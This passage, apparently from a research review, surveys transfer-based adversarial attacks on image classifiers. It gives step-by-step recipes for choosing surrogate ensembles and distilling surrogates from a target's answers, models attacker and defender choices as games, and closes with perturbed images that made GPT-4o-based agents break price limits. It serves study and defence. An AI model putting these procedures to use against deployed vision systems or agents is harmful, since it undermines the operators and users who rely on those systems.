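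These results are hard to reconcile with the plateau at five models. One possible reason, according to Liu, Chen and colleagues, is that the surrogates' gradients increasingly cancel as the ensemble grows. In their tests, MI-FGSM, which averages the surrogates, fell short of the logarithmic trend, while algorithms that reduce the disagreement between surrogates followed it. Maho and colleagues also used plain averaging, so cancellation may have limited the gains from their larger ensembles.

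But this can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues also averaged logits and still gained 20 points with MI-FGSM. A small average gradient also may not be a problem in itself, because MI-FGSM uses only the gradient's signs and so takes a full step even when the surrogates' gradients mostly cancel. More likely, the signs that remain carry little information.

The choice of measure may also matter, because a few images that are hard to attack can keep the transferability score low while the success rate at a fixed epsilon continues to rise. There is no direct evidence for either possibility yet.

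The newer studies also don't show that selection is unnecessary. They mainly vary the number of surrogates, whereas the 2023 comparison tested a few chosen models against many random ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the results of small ensembles varied widely with the models in them, as one would expect if selection matters. A useful test would compare three surrogates chosen by FiT with 20 or 64 random ones on many targets, with the same total compute and an algorithm that handles conflicting gradients. For now, an attacker with plenty of compute has good reason to use a large ensemble, and one who can run only three models should choose them carefully.

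### Choosing surrogates that differ

The composition of an ensemble matters as well as its size. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) found that an ensemble of only convolutional networks transferred poorly to vision transformers, while ensembles of mostly transformers still worked well on convolutional networks. Four surrogates did about 20% better than two on both kinds of target. The 20 convolutional networks in the 2025 study did much better against transformers, so using many surrogates can apparently make up for some lack of variety, at least at 16/255.

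Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, choose surrogates by the cosine similarity of their gradients. Their procedure needs no access to the target:

1. Compute the average cosine between the gradients of every pair of candidates on a sample of pictures.
2. Start with the pair that has the lowest cosine.
3. For each remaining candidate, find its highest cosine with any model already in the ensemble. Add the candidate for which this number is lowest.
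4. Repeat the third step until the ensemble is large enough.

They tested this on object detectors, which locate objects in a scene, with a painted pattern on a simulated car. Patterns made with an ensemble of two closely related detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, transferred far worse than those made with dissimilar pairs. Success rose as the ensemble grew from two models to four, but a fifth added almost nothing, which they attribute to its gradients overlapping with those of the other four. The setting differs greatly from faint noise on a photograph, so the numbers don't carry over, but the comparison of similar and dissimilar pairs agrees with the four-pixel example.

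The rule could favour a useless model, because gradients that are close to random have a cosine near zero with those of every other model and so count as different. Liu, Wang and colleagues warn that very different gradients conflict, and they rely on a separate step to realign them. They also found that a single surrogate worked better when its gradients resembled those of the other models. A sensible rule would first discard surrogates that transfer poorly, as TransQ can, and then look for variety among the rest.

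### Adjusting an ensemble with the target's scores

An attacker who receives confidence scores from the target can avoid choosing surrogates in advance. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) keep a fixed ensemble of about 20 surrogates and use queries to adjust each one's weight. The attacker starts with equal weights, computes an altered image and submits it to the target. If the image fails, the attacker picks one surrogate and computes two new images, one with that surrogate's weight raised slightly and one with it lowered slightly. The attacker submits both, keeps the weights that brought the target closer to the desired answer, and moves on to another surrogate.

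The search is short because it covers about 20 weights instead of 150,528 colour values. Cai and colleagues report success rates above 90% for targeted attacks with an average of three queries per image, and above 99% for untargeted attacks with one or two. The first query submits an image made with equal ensemble weights, so the untargeted figure suggests that the ensemble alone fooled the target on many images. The targets were older public networks such as VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, so the results don't show that three queries would be enough against an unfamiliar modern system.

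### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

When no available model resembles the target, an attacker can train one. The attacker submits images to the target, records its outputs and trains a surrogate to reproduce them, a process called distillation. For a single attack, the surrogate only has to match the target on images close to the one the attacker wants to alter.

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, build an attack on this idea and prove that, under certain assumptions, it succeeds within a fixed number of rounds. It works as follows:

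1. Take 10,000 images, select the 299 closest to the picture under attack, and ask the target to label them. Add the picture itself.
2. Train a small network on these 300 examples.
3. Run MI-FGSM on this surrogate to find an image that fools it, within epsilon of the original.
4. Submit that image to the target. If it works, stop.
5. If it fails, add the image and the target's answer to the training examples and retrain the surrogate. Restrict the next search to a smaller region around the failed image, and return to the third step.

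The size of the smaller region depends on how far apart the last two attempts were. If $z_j$ is the image from round *j* and $z_0$ is the original, the next image must lie within

$$\rho_j=t\,\|z_j-z_{j-1}\|_\infty$$

of $z_j$, where *t* is slightly below 1. Successive attempts therefore get closer and closer together.

The proof combines this shrinking distance with two properties of the surrogate. It must reproduce the target's label on every training example with some confidence to spare, so that half the gap between its top two scores exceeds a constant κ. Its gradients must also be bounded, so that moving by a distance *r* changes no score by more than γ*r*. Once two successive attempts are closer than κ/γ, the surrogate must give them the same label. The newer image fools the surrogate, so that label is wrong. But for the older image, which is in the training set, the surrogate's label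 is the target's own answer. The older image must therefore have fooled the target already, and the attack would have stopped there. This happens by round *n* − 1 at the latest, where *n* satisfies

$$t^{\,n-1}\epsilon\le\frac{\kappa}{\gamma}$$

The guarantee also assumes that the attack finds an image that fools the surrogate in every round, and it depends mainly on this assumption. If the target has no vulnerable image within epsilon, every attempt fails, and the surrogate learns the correct label for each one. Eventually the search region becomes so small that the surrogate gives the correct label everywhere inside it. No image can then fool the surrogate, so the assumption no longer holds, whatever surrogate the attacker trains. The result shows that the attack can't keep fooling the surrogate forever without also fooling the target, but it doesn't show in advance that a particular target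 is vulnerable.

The number of rounds can also exceed the attacker's budget. In the experiments, *t* was 0.99 and the starting epsilon was 0.125, or about 32/255. If a change of 1/255 flips the surrogate's label for the original picture, then κ/γ is below 1/255 and the bound is more than 344 rounds. On ImageNet, the attack had a budget of 500 queries, and the initial training set used 300 of them, leaving 200. The guarantee covers an attack with this budget only if the surrogate is fairly resistant to small changes.

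The attack nevertheless succeeded on all 100 test pictures for each target. Against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet that returned only labels, it took an average of 488 queries and changed the most altered colour value by an average of 0.153, or 39/255. GeoDA, a query-based attack, needed 0.180 and slightly more queries. The average of 0.153 is above the starting limit of 0.125, and Chistyakova and Pautov don't explain why. It is also more than twice the 16/255 common in transfer experiments, so the perturbation would probably be noticeable to many people.

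The advantage also depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. Against a ViT-B, the attack made the smallest perturbations under the maximum norm, but two attacks designed for transformers made perturbations with smaller Euclidean norms (38.8 and 34.5, compared with 49.3).

Chistyakova and Pautov compared their method only with query-based attacks, so their experiments don't show whether training a surrogate is better than choosing a public one. FiT makes 200 preliminary queries once, then a few more for each picture to find the right perturbation length. The trained surrogate has to start again for each picture, so 100 pictures would take about 48,800 queries. Training a surrogate therefore makes sense only for a few valuable pictures, or for a target that no public model resembles.

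## Choosing when the target's defence is unknown

At a small epsilon, the best surrogate is defended if the target is defended and undefended if it isn't, so an attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended has to guess. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which the defender chooses whether to deploy a defended model and the attacker chooses whether to use a defended surrogate.

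The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. The attacker's payoff is the target's error under attack. A player who always makes the same choice has a pure strategy, and one who chooses at random with fixed probabilities has a mixed strategy. If both players choose without seeing the other's choice, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. If the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice, it is a sequential, or Stackelberg, game.

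### The surrogate game

For the attack VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, at 4/255, the attacker's payoffs are:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

No pair of pure strategies is stable. If the attacker always uses a defended surrogate, the defender does better with an undefended model (34.84% against 36.41%). The attacker then switches to an undefended surrogate and gets 58.16%.

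Suppose the attacker uses an undefended surrogate with probability *p*. As *p* rises, the expected error of an undefended target rises and that of a defended target falls. The defender will pick whichever is lower, so the attacker's best guarantee is where the two are equal:

$$58.16p+34.84(1-p)=30.01p+36.41(1-p)$$

This gives *p* = 1.57/29.72, or 5.28%. The defender's probability *q* of using an undefended model must likewise make the attacker's two surrogates equally good:

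$$58.16q+30.01(1-q)=34.84q+36.41(1-q)$$

This gives *q* = 6.40/29.72, or 21.53%. The expected error, called the value of the game, is then 36.07%.

The attacker's mixture guards against the worst case, but an attacker who has some idea of how common defences are can do better with a pure strategy. In this game, the defended surrogate is the better choice only if the target is more than 78.47% likely to be defended. At even odds, using the undefended surrogate gives an expected error of 44.1%, compared with 35.6% for the defended one.

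With the same attack on CIFAR-10, neither the attacker nor the defender needs a mixed strategy. A defended target has a lower error than an undefended one against either surrogate, although the gap is small when the surrogate is defended (29.47% versus 29.82%). The defender therefore always deploys a defended model, and the attacker always uses a defended surrogate.

### What disclosure costs the defender

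Suppose the defender reveals whether the ImageNet model is defended. The attacker then matches the surrogate to the model, so the error is 58.16% for an undefended model and 36.41% for a defended one. The defender therefore chooses the defended model, and disclosure raises the error from 36.07% to 36.41%, about 3 more errors per 1,000 attacked images. On CIFAR-10, disclosure changes nothing, because the attacker could already predict the defender's choice.

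Fenaux and colleagues solved this game for nine attacks on both datasets. Disclosure made the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points. They conclude that hiding the existence of a defence can improve security.

The benefit comes from keeping the outcome of a random choice secret. A defender who always deploys a defended model gains nothing from secrecy if the attacker guesses this. But if the defender announces that the model is undefended with probability 21.53% and hides only the result of the draw, the attacker still can't get more than 36.07%. In the sequential game, Fenaux and colleagues let the defender commit only to a pure strategy, so their comparison combines the effect of disclosure with the effect of being unable to randomise.

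### Choosing the algorithm as well

In the attack-and-surrogate game, the attacker chooses any of the nine algorithms together with either kind of surrogate, so there are 18 options. On ImageNet, the attacker's equilibrium strategy uses only two of them:

| Attacker's option | Probability | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS, undefended surrogate | 4.18% | 67.96% | 32.01% |
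| VNI-FGSM, defended surrogate | 95.82% | 34.84% | 36.41% |

The defender now uses an undefended model 11.73% of the time, and disclosure raises the value of the game only from 36.23% to 36.41%. On CIFAR-10, the attacker always uses VNI-FGSM with a defended surrogate, the defender always uses a defended model, and disclosure again has no effect.

Admix causes the highest error on undefended ImageNet targets (71.09%) but isn't part of the equilibrium. With an undefended surrogate, it causes an error of only 30.49% on defended targets, which the attacker faces 88% of the time. The expected error it causes against the defender's mixture is 35.3%, about a point below OPS. An attacker who is unsure about the target therefore shouldn't just mix the best attack against each kind of target.

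### Tests that use only undefended surrogates

Fenaux and colleagues also solved a version of the game in which the attacker can choose any algorithm but must use an undefended surrogate, as in many published benchmarks. In this version, the defender always deploys a defended model and the attacker always uses OPS. The error is 16.89% on CIFAR-10 and 32.01% on ImageNet, compared with 29.47% and 36.23% when the attacker can also use a defended surrogate.

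They conclude that benchmarks of this kind understate the error an attack adds by a factor of 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on ImageNet. Both factors compare added error, which for CIFAR-10 is the 17.19 and 4.61 points given earlier. For ImageNet, the calculation is:

$$\frac{36.23-28.34}{32.01-28.34}=2.15$$

This isn't quite consistent, because the 36.23% is for a defender who sometimes uses an undefended model, which makes fewer errors without an attack. Subtracting that defender's average error without an attack, 27.86%, gives a factor of 2.28. The ImageNet ratio for total error is only 1.1. Even so, a test of a defended model that leaves out defended surrogates misses the attacks most likely to work.

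### Why the defender mixes at all

On ImageNet, secrecy is useful only because defended models are about 4 points less accurate to begin with. If the payoff for VNI-FGSM is added error instead of total error, the game becomes:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 33.94 points | 1.67 points |
| Defended surrogate | 10.62 points | 8.07 points |

A defended model is now better against both surrogates, so the defender has no reason to randomise its choice or keep it secret. With added error as the measure, secrecy helps the defender in only four of the 18 games, by at most 0.27 points.

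Total error is the right payoff if the attacker alters every image, which is unlikely for a real system. The table below shows the error over all images when the attacker alters only some of them with VNI-FGSM.

| Share of images attacked | Defended, disclosed | Undefended, disclosed | Best secret strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.41% | 58.16% | 36.07% |
| 50% | 32.38% | 41.19% | 31.76% |
| 16% | 29.63% | 29.65% | 28.83% |
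| 10% | 29.15% | 27.61% | 27.61% |

Secrecy is most useful at a share of about 16%, where it saves 0.8 points. Below about 13%, the defender should always use the undefended model, because the accuracy lost to the defence outweighs the protection. So the share of attacked images can matter much more than whether the attacker knows about the defence. (This assumes that all errors are equally harmful. A defender who cares mostly about errors an attacker causes would keep the defence at a much lower share.)

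The payoffs are also averages over public models. The mixed equilibrium depends on a 1.57-point difference between two of these averages, so a different selection of models could remove that equilibrium. The gain from secrecy also varies with the defended surrogate, from 0.34 points with the median one to 0.41 with the most robust and 0.53 with the least robust. All three gains are small. A defender choosing a particular model should measure that model instead of relying on the averages.

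### A larger epsilon changes the game

Epsilon is fixed in these games, although it can determine which surrogate is better. *Defense That Attacks* tested other models at 16/255, and its accuracies give these payoffs:

| | Standard target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard surrogate | 67.12% | 51.91% |
| Adversarially trained surrogate | 73.42% | 86.84% |

The adversarially trained surrogate is better against both kinds of target, so the attacker doesn't need to know which kind the defender has chosen. The defender's best response is a standard model, with an error of 73.42%, whether or not the choice is public. If the payoff is added error instead, the adversarially trained model is better for the defender by about half a percentage point, and disclosing the choice still makes no difference.

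This game shows that the mixed equilibrium at 4/255 can't be assumed to hold at other perturbation sizes. The game uses one attack algorithm and lightly trained defences, so it doesn't establish that secrecy is always useless at 16/255. An attacker who can choose epsilon also has more options than the game allows.

### Repeated attempts and more detailed disclosure

Randomising the defence is risky if the attacker can try again. Suppose an image fools the undefended model but not the defended one, and the system picks between them at random for each submission, choosing the undefended model with the equilibrium probability of 21.53%. A single attempt succeeds 21.53% of the time, but the chance of at least one success is 70% in five attempts and 91% in ten. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that randomness in a defence can directly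 increase its vulnerability to repeated attempts, and that defences often don't need it to stay robust.

The defender can avoid this by choosing one model at random and keeping it. But the attacker may then work out from a few attempts which kind of model it is, after which secrecy no longer helps.

Disclosure in the surrogate game also reveals only whether a defence exists. More detail could help the attacker much more. For example, the success of Wang, Zheng and colleagues' attacks on the purifier DiffPure depended heavily on which surrogate purifier they used. The loss of under one point from revealing that a defence exists is therefore no reason to think that revealing its design would do equally little harm.

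### Giving the defender better options

The defender in the surrogate game can choose only between two existing kinds of model. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) studied a similar game in which the defender can train a new model for defence. Their attacker picks a public surrogate and an attack algorithm but can't train a model or run a query-based attack.

In the initial setup, the attacker chose among four public surrogates and used one algorithm, PGD. The defender had four models, each trained to resist attacks from one of the surrogates. When both sides randomise their choices optimally, the defender's accuracy is 73.0%. A single model trained against all four surrogates, chosen with equal probability, had an accuracy between 90.4% and 96.3% against each of the four attacks. The defender could therefore disclose that it uses this model and still gain at least 17 percentage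 points.

The full method, PubDef, uses three or four surrogates trained in different ways, such as by ordinary or adversarial training. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the training procedure was the most important difference between surrogates, which supports the surrogate game's emphasis on defended and undefended models. They tested PubDef with 24 public surrogates and 11 algorithms, and assumed that the attacker knows the defence and picks the best combination against it.

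On ImageNet, the PubDef model was about 62% accurate under the worst of these attacks, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model of the same architecture. Without an attack, it was about 79% accurate, 2 points below an undefended model. The gain of about 26 points under attack is far larger than any gain from secrecy in the games of Fenaux and colleagues. However, it depends on the attacker using public models, and the test did not include attackers who train a new surrogate.

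An attacker could also have better options than the game allows. An ensemble of one defended and one undefended surrogate, which Fenaux and colleagues did not include among the attacker's choices, might work reasonably well against both kinds of target. If it caused an error of 50% on undefended targets and 35% on defended ones, its expected error against the defender's 21.53% mixture would be 38.2%, above the game's value of 36.07%.

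### Attackers with unknown costs and beliefs

A Nash equilibrium is useful advice only if each player knows the other's options and payoffs. In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) argue that this assumption is unrealistic in security, where a defender rarely knows what an attacker wants or believes. They use adversarial risk analysis, a method for advising one side that treats the other side's decision as uncertain.

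The attacker in their model may have to pay to carry out an attack. Let $u_{\text{pass}}(a)$ be the attacker's utility if attack *a* gets past the classifier, $u_{\text{caught}}(a)$ the utility if it doesn't, both after costs, and $P(a)$ the chance of being caught as the attacker sees it. The attacker chooses the attack with the highest expected utility:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\ \big[(1-P(a))\,u_{\text{pass}}(a)+P(a)\,u_{\text{caught}}(a)\big]$$

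The defender doesn't know these numbers, so proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a probability distribution for each of the attacker's utilities, costs and beliefs.
2. Draw one value from each distribution and compute the best attack for that attacker.
3. Repeat many times. The share of draws in which an attack comes out best is the estimate of its probability.
4. Choose the response with the highest expected utility, given those probabilities.

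In the surrogate game, suppose the attacker uses VNI-FGSM on ImageNet and estimates the chance that the target is defended. The defender doesn't know this estimate and considers every value from 50% to 100% equally likely. The attacker uses a defended surrogate if the estimate is above 78.47%, so the probability of a defended surrogate is 43%. The expected error is then 32.8% for a defended model and 48.1% for an undefended one. If using a defended surrogate carries a penalty for the attacker equivalent to 3 points of error, this probability falls to 23% and the defended model's expected error falls to 31.5%.

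The defender should choose the defended model in both cases and has no reason to randomise. An undefended model would be better only if the defender were more than 94.72% sure that the attacker would use a defended surrogate.

Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on 4,601 emails, where the attacker could add one word to a spam message to get it past a filter. An ordinary filter did much worse on the altered messages, while theirs stayed above 90% accuracy. They also compared their filter with a game-theoretic one that treats the attacker's beliefs as known. The two performed similarly when the assumed beliefs were nearly correct, but theirs did better when the attacker's actual beliefs differed. It did worse if the defender exaggerated the uncertainty.

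This is a favourable test, because the simulated attacker's utilities and costs were set to the averages the defender had assumed. To use the method, the defender must also guess what the attacker believes about the defender, which may depend on what the attacker thinks the defender believes, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping when no more information is available.

Computation also limits the method, because a message of *n* words has 2ⁿ possible altered versions and a photograph has far more. The method is more practical for choosing from a short list of surrogates, algorithms and values of epsilon than for altering individual pixels.

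### Defending against transfer and query-based attacks together

The defender may also not know whether the attacker will use a surrogate or query the target. Zimmer and Karame (*Tuning for Two Adversaries*, 2025) found that ordinary training settings can make a model more robust to one of these attacks and less robust to the other. They varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's weights, and three other settings.

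Training with a low learning rate tends to produce a model whose loss has sharper curvature with respect to the input. The model's gradients then align less with those of a typical surrogate, so fewer attacks transfer. But the sharper curvature also means a smaller perturbation can fool the model, which helps an attacker who can search for one with queries.

They tested CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 with a transfer attack computed on ten surrogates and a query-based attack limited to 500 queries. These are the accuracies of a single ResNet-18:

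| Learning rate | No attack | Transfer attack | Query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.0008 | 87% | 39% | 21% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |

The largest reported improvements are 64 points against transfer attacks and 28 against query-based ones, both for groups of models trained on separate parts of the data. Few operators would accept the tradeoff on ImageNet, where reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20% but lowered accuracy without an attack from 69% to 47%.

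All ten surrogates used default training settings, so lowering the target's learning rate also made it less similar to them. An attacker who guessed the target's settings and trained surrogates to match might recover some of the lost attack success.

The first and last rows of the table form another game. If the defender can use only these two models and discloses which one is in use, the defender's best choice is the learning rate of 0.0001, and the attacker uses queries to cause an error of 87%. With a secret mixture of the two, the error is about 79.5%. Secrecy helps much more here than in the surrogate game, but a single model with a learning rate of 0.0008 does just as well without secrecy, since its worst error is 79%.

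A search over 100 combinations of all four settings found a better single model, with 51% accuracy under the transfer attack and 30% under the query-based one. Adversarial training reached 69% and 68%, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered images. A defender therefore doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of protection, although Zimmer and Karame note that adversarial training can take up to 40 hours of GPU time per model.

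### What an attack reveals about the attacker

After an attack, a defender may be able to infer something about the attacker's choices. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) describes an attacker by knowledge (the model the attacker believes the defender uses), capability (the set of allowed perturbations) and objective (the kind of error the attacker wants). Knowledge corresponds roughly to the surrogate, and capability to epsilon and the norm.

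An attack on a linear model provably doesn't identify its attacker. For any observed attack, even if the defender knows two of the three things, some value of the third makes that attack optimal.

In the four-pixel example, different surrogates can produce the same perturbation. A sign step on a surrogate with weights (3, −2, 1, 2) or (1, −5, 1, 1) lowers the first, third and fourth pixels by 8/255 and raises the second by the same amount. A defender who sees this perturbation learns the signs of the surrogate's weights and the size of the step, but not the magnitudes of the weights.

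SHERLOC searches for an attacker whose best attacks would most closely match the observed ones. With linear models, it reproduced the attacks almost perfectly but often recovered little about the real attacker. With polynomial models, whose gradients vary with the input, it recovered the attacker's capability and objective almost exactly in synthetic tests but was much worse at recovering the attacker's knowledge. On a scale where 0 is no better than the defender's initial guess and 1 is as good as knowing the truth, it scored about 0.5 for knowledge with 12 inputs, and increasing the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 hardly helped.

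An inaccurate picture of the attacker can still be useful. Choi and colleagues trained defences against the attackers that SHERLOC had inferred, and report getting about 90–100% of the improvement they would have got from knowing the real attacker. But the possible improvement was often small. In one test on handwritten digits, knowing the real attacker raised the model's probability for the correct class by only 0.065, and SHERLOC achieved 95–97% of that.

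The method would need more information than the defender of a photograph classifier usually has. It compares each altered input with the original, which an attacker has no reason to provide, and assumes the defender knows the general form of the attacker's optimisation problem. The experiments used linear and polynomial models with at most 30 inputs, far fewer than the colour values in a photograph.

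## Evidence from deployed vision systems

Most of the targets in the experiments described so far were public networks. The researchers knew every class the target could return, sent it the altered image directly, and usually counted an error when its top class was wrong. A deployed system can differ on all of these points. Some differences make an attack harder, while others only make its success harder to measure.

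### What deployment changes

An attacker usually doesn't know a commercial system's training data, or even its full list of labels. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, show a picture of a baseball that Amazon's image-recognition service labelled "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). All three labels are correct, but a test that scores only the top label against the expected one, "Baseball", would count an error before any attack.

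Many applications ignore labels below a confidence threshold, so an attack's success can depend on the threshold. Suppose an upload filter blocks a picture if the model's confidence in "weapon" is at least 50%. An attack that lowers this confidence from 80% to 45% gets the picture through, even if "weapon" is still the top label. The same attack would fail if the threshold were 30%.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, note that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice they form part of larger pipelines. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, give Facebook's spam detection as an example. Its first layers block large-scale attacks, such as those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the end. The output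 depends on several layers and doesn't appear immediately, so an attacker who fails may not learn which layer stopped the attack.

The share of altered images that will fool several models is hard to predict from the share that fools each one. Suppose 40% of altered images fool one model and 30% fool a second. If the failures were independent, 12% would fool both. But models that share a weakness tend to fail on the same images, so the true figure could be as high as 30%. It could also be zero if the two models fail on different images.

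Resizing and compression can weaken a faint perturbation before the image reaches the model. Query limits make attackers more dependent on surrogate models. If people review the system's low-confidence predictions, an attack has to produce a wrong prediction with high confidence to avoid review.

### How assumptions about access change the ranking

In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker knows and can observe. Many of the transfer attacks assume surrogates trained on much the same data as the target. None of the attacks uses a large amount of data that only partly resembles the target's training data, although the researchers consider this perhaps the most relevant practical case. Few attackers can sample from a company's private training set, but they can collect pictures from the internet.

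A comparison of three query-based attacks shows how much these assumptions matter. One paper reported that its method, ODS-RGF, needed fewer queries than the older Square Attack, which changes the image by random search. But ODS-RGF used four surrogates for guidance, while Square Attack used none. Suya, Suri and colleagues gave Square Attack the same help in a version called Hybrid-Square, which first tries an image computed on the surrogates and runs Square Attack only if that image fails.

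| Attack | Uses the four surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

The average was 117 queries, so the attack probably transferred at the first attempt for most images. If each remaining image needed 2,317 queries, Square Attack would have been needed for only about 5% of the images. That high rate of transfer depends on surrogates whose training data closely match the target's. An attacker on a commercial service may have no such surrogates, which would reduce the advantage over Square Attack.

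The feedback a service returns also matters. Most commercial services return scores for only a few top labels, but Suya, Suri and colleagues found only one attack designed for this setting. They adapted Square Attack to it, assuming that the attacker wants a particular wrong label and sees only the top label's confidence. The adapted attack beat the existing one, but SignFlip, which uses only the label, mostly did better than both. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so the ranking reflects how much work researchers have put into each setting. A low success rate in a neglected setting is therefore weak evidence that a service is safe.

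The ranking of attacks also depends on computing time. When Suya, Suri and colleagues ran targeted transfer attacks for 100 steps, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM. But it was nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had the same computing time. With enough steps, its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80%.

Running an attack for more steps doesn't always make it more successful. Against one adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, while the loss on the surrogate kept rising. An attacker who couldn't query the target would therefore have had no way to tell that the attack had passed its best point.

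### Four commercial services in 2022

Mao and colleagues tested transfer attacks on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud, in what they describe as the first large systematic study of such attacks on these kinds of services. The companies have had years to change their models since then, so the results are useful mainly for checking which laboratory findings also hold for deployed systems.

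The main test used photographs from ten ImageNet classes. A second used photographs of faces, which three of the services classified by gender. Epsilon was 0.1 (25.5/255), which left some visible noise.

Mao and colleagues used 20 surrogates. Eighteen were ResNets that differed in depth (18, 34 or 50 layers), in whether they had been pre-trained on all of ImageNet, and in whether their final training used ordinary, augmented or attacked pictures. The other two were a VGG-16 and an Inception V3. They combined each surrogate with nine attack algorithms, which made 180 settings, and applied each setting to 200 photographs, which produced 36,000 altered images.

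From each service's labels for the unaltered photographs, they listed by hand those that fitted each class. They ignored labels below 50% confidence for Google and Amazon, and below 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which gave low scores to many labels. An attack succeeded if no label listed for the photograph's class reached the threshold.

The table gives the error under attack. The FGSM column is only approximate because the regression it comes from, which Mao and colleagues fitted to their results, assumes that an algorithm adds the same number of points on every service.

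| Service | Average over nine algorithms | FGSM | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 30% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 26% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 14% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 14% | 25.4% |

These rates include errors the services would have made without an attack, which could account for much of the lowest rates. Mao and colleagues also warn against using the results to rank the services, because their thresholds and label lists differ.

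The attack in the last column moved each colour value up or down by 0.1 at random, and tried up to 1,000 such patterns until one fooled the surrogate. It did not use the surrogate's gradient, but it did better than FGSM on all four services.

At an epsilon this large, much of the damage probably comes from the amount of noise rather than its direction. The experiment is close to the random-noise control that the comparison of tests at 4/255 and 16/255 lacked. The control is imperfect because the surrogate still filtered the patterns, and a picture that random noise can change is probably an easy one. Still, a high error rate at 25.5/255 is poor evidence that the surrogate resembled the target.

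### Which laboratory findings held

| Laboratory finding | Result on the commercial services |
|---|---|
| FGSM transfers better than PGD, and PGD better than the Carlini-Wagner attack | Held |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Some succeeded, under a looser definition |
| A larger maximum-norm limit improves transfer | Held in part; the Euclidean norm was a much better predictor |
| Simpler surrogates transfer better | Did not hold for depth |
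| VGG networks are the best surrogates | Did not hold; no architecture dominated |
| A larger gap between logits on the surrogate improves transfer | Did not hold; the gap between softmax confidences was a better predictor |

FGSM caused about 7 percentage points more error than PGD. This agrees with the laboratory result that an iterated attack can overfit its surrogate. It doesn't show that FGSM is the best choice today, because none of the nine algorithms used momentum or random resizing, which were designed to reduce overfitting.

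Mao and colleagues counted a targeted attack as successful if a service returned the surrogate's wrong label, which happened for 2.9% to 10.0% of the altered images. The label counted even if the algorithm hadn't aimed for it or the service also returned the correct one. An attacker who needs a particular label, chosen in advance, would probably succeed less often.

The finding on simple surrogates doesn't directly contradict Demontis and colleagues, who compared stronger and weaker regularisation within one type of model, whereas Mao and colleagues compared network depths. ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well as surrogates on objects, and the 18-layer version did better on gender. VGG-16 caused 7.8 points more error than VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 were no better than VGG-11. Mao and colleagues conclude that a medium depth is best. A jump at a single depth could also come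 from one lucky training run, and retraining each network several times would help check this.

Pre-training reduced error under attack by 1.8 points but raised the share of images that received the surrogate's wrong label by 2.0 points. Mao and colleagues infer that similarity between models is hard to define, since both rates should have moved in the same direction if similarity were a single quantity. Both effects are small, however.

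Their regression also estimates how much each choice mattered. In the object test, the service explained 64.5% of the variation in error and the algorithm a further 24.3%. The surrogate's pre-training and training data explained only 1.1%, and its depth almost nothing. They therefore advise anyone who wants to improve a transfer attack to start with the algorithm.

This ranking depends on the range of choices tested. The regression covered only 18 ResNets, while Maho and colleagues compared 48 networks from many families and found that the surrogate mattered about as much as the algorithm. A narrow range of surrogates will explain little of the variation in results even if surrogates matter a great deal. The regression does show that changing the depth or training data of one kind of network is unlikely to make up for a weak algorithm.

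Altered images also transferred better when the surrogate had misclassified the original photograph. An attacker who can choose among many pictures may therefore do better than the averages in the table.

### Commercial vision-language models

Recent studies have mostly moved from services that return labels to vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in words. These answers don't come from a fixed list of classes, so each study needs its own definition of an error.

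*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) altered pictures to make AI agents break limits on price. It tested perturbations on OpenAI's GPT-4o and varied the open models used as surrogates:

| Surrogates | Success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 13% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 16% |
| Both | 41% |
| Both and MiniGPT-4 | 43% |
| All of these and InternVL | 45% |

Adding a second surrogate raised the success rate far more than a second attempt would have. An attacker who sent one image from each single-surrogate attack would have succeeded at least once in no more than 29% of cases (13% plus 16%). The joint attack succeeded in 41%, so it must have found images that neither surrogate produced alone. The third and fourth surrogates added only 2 points each, similar to the plateau that Maho and colleagues found with random ensembles.

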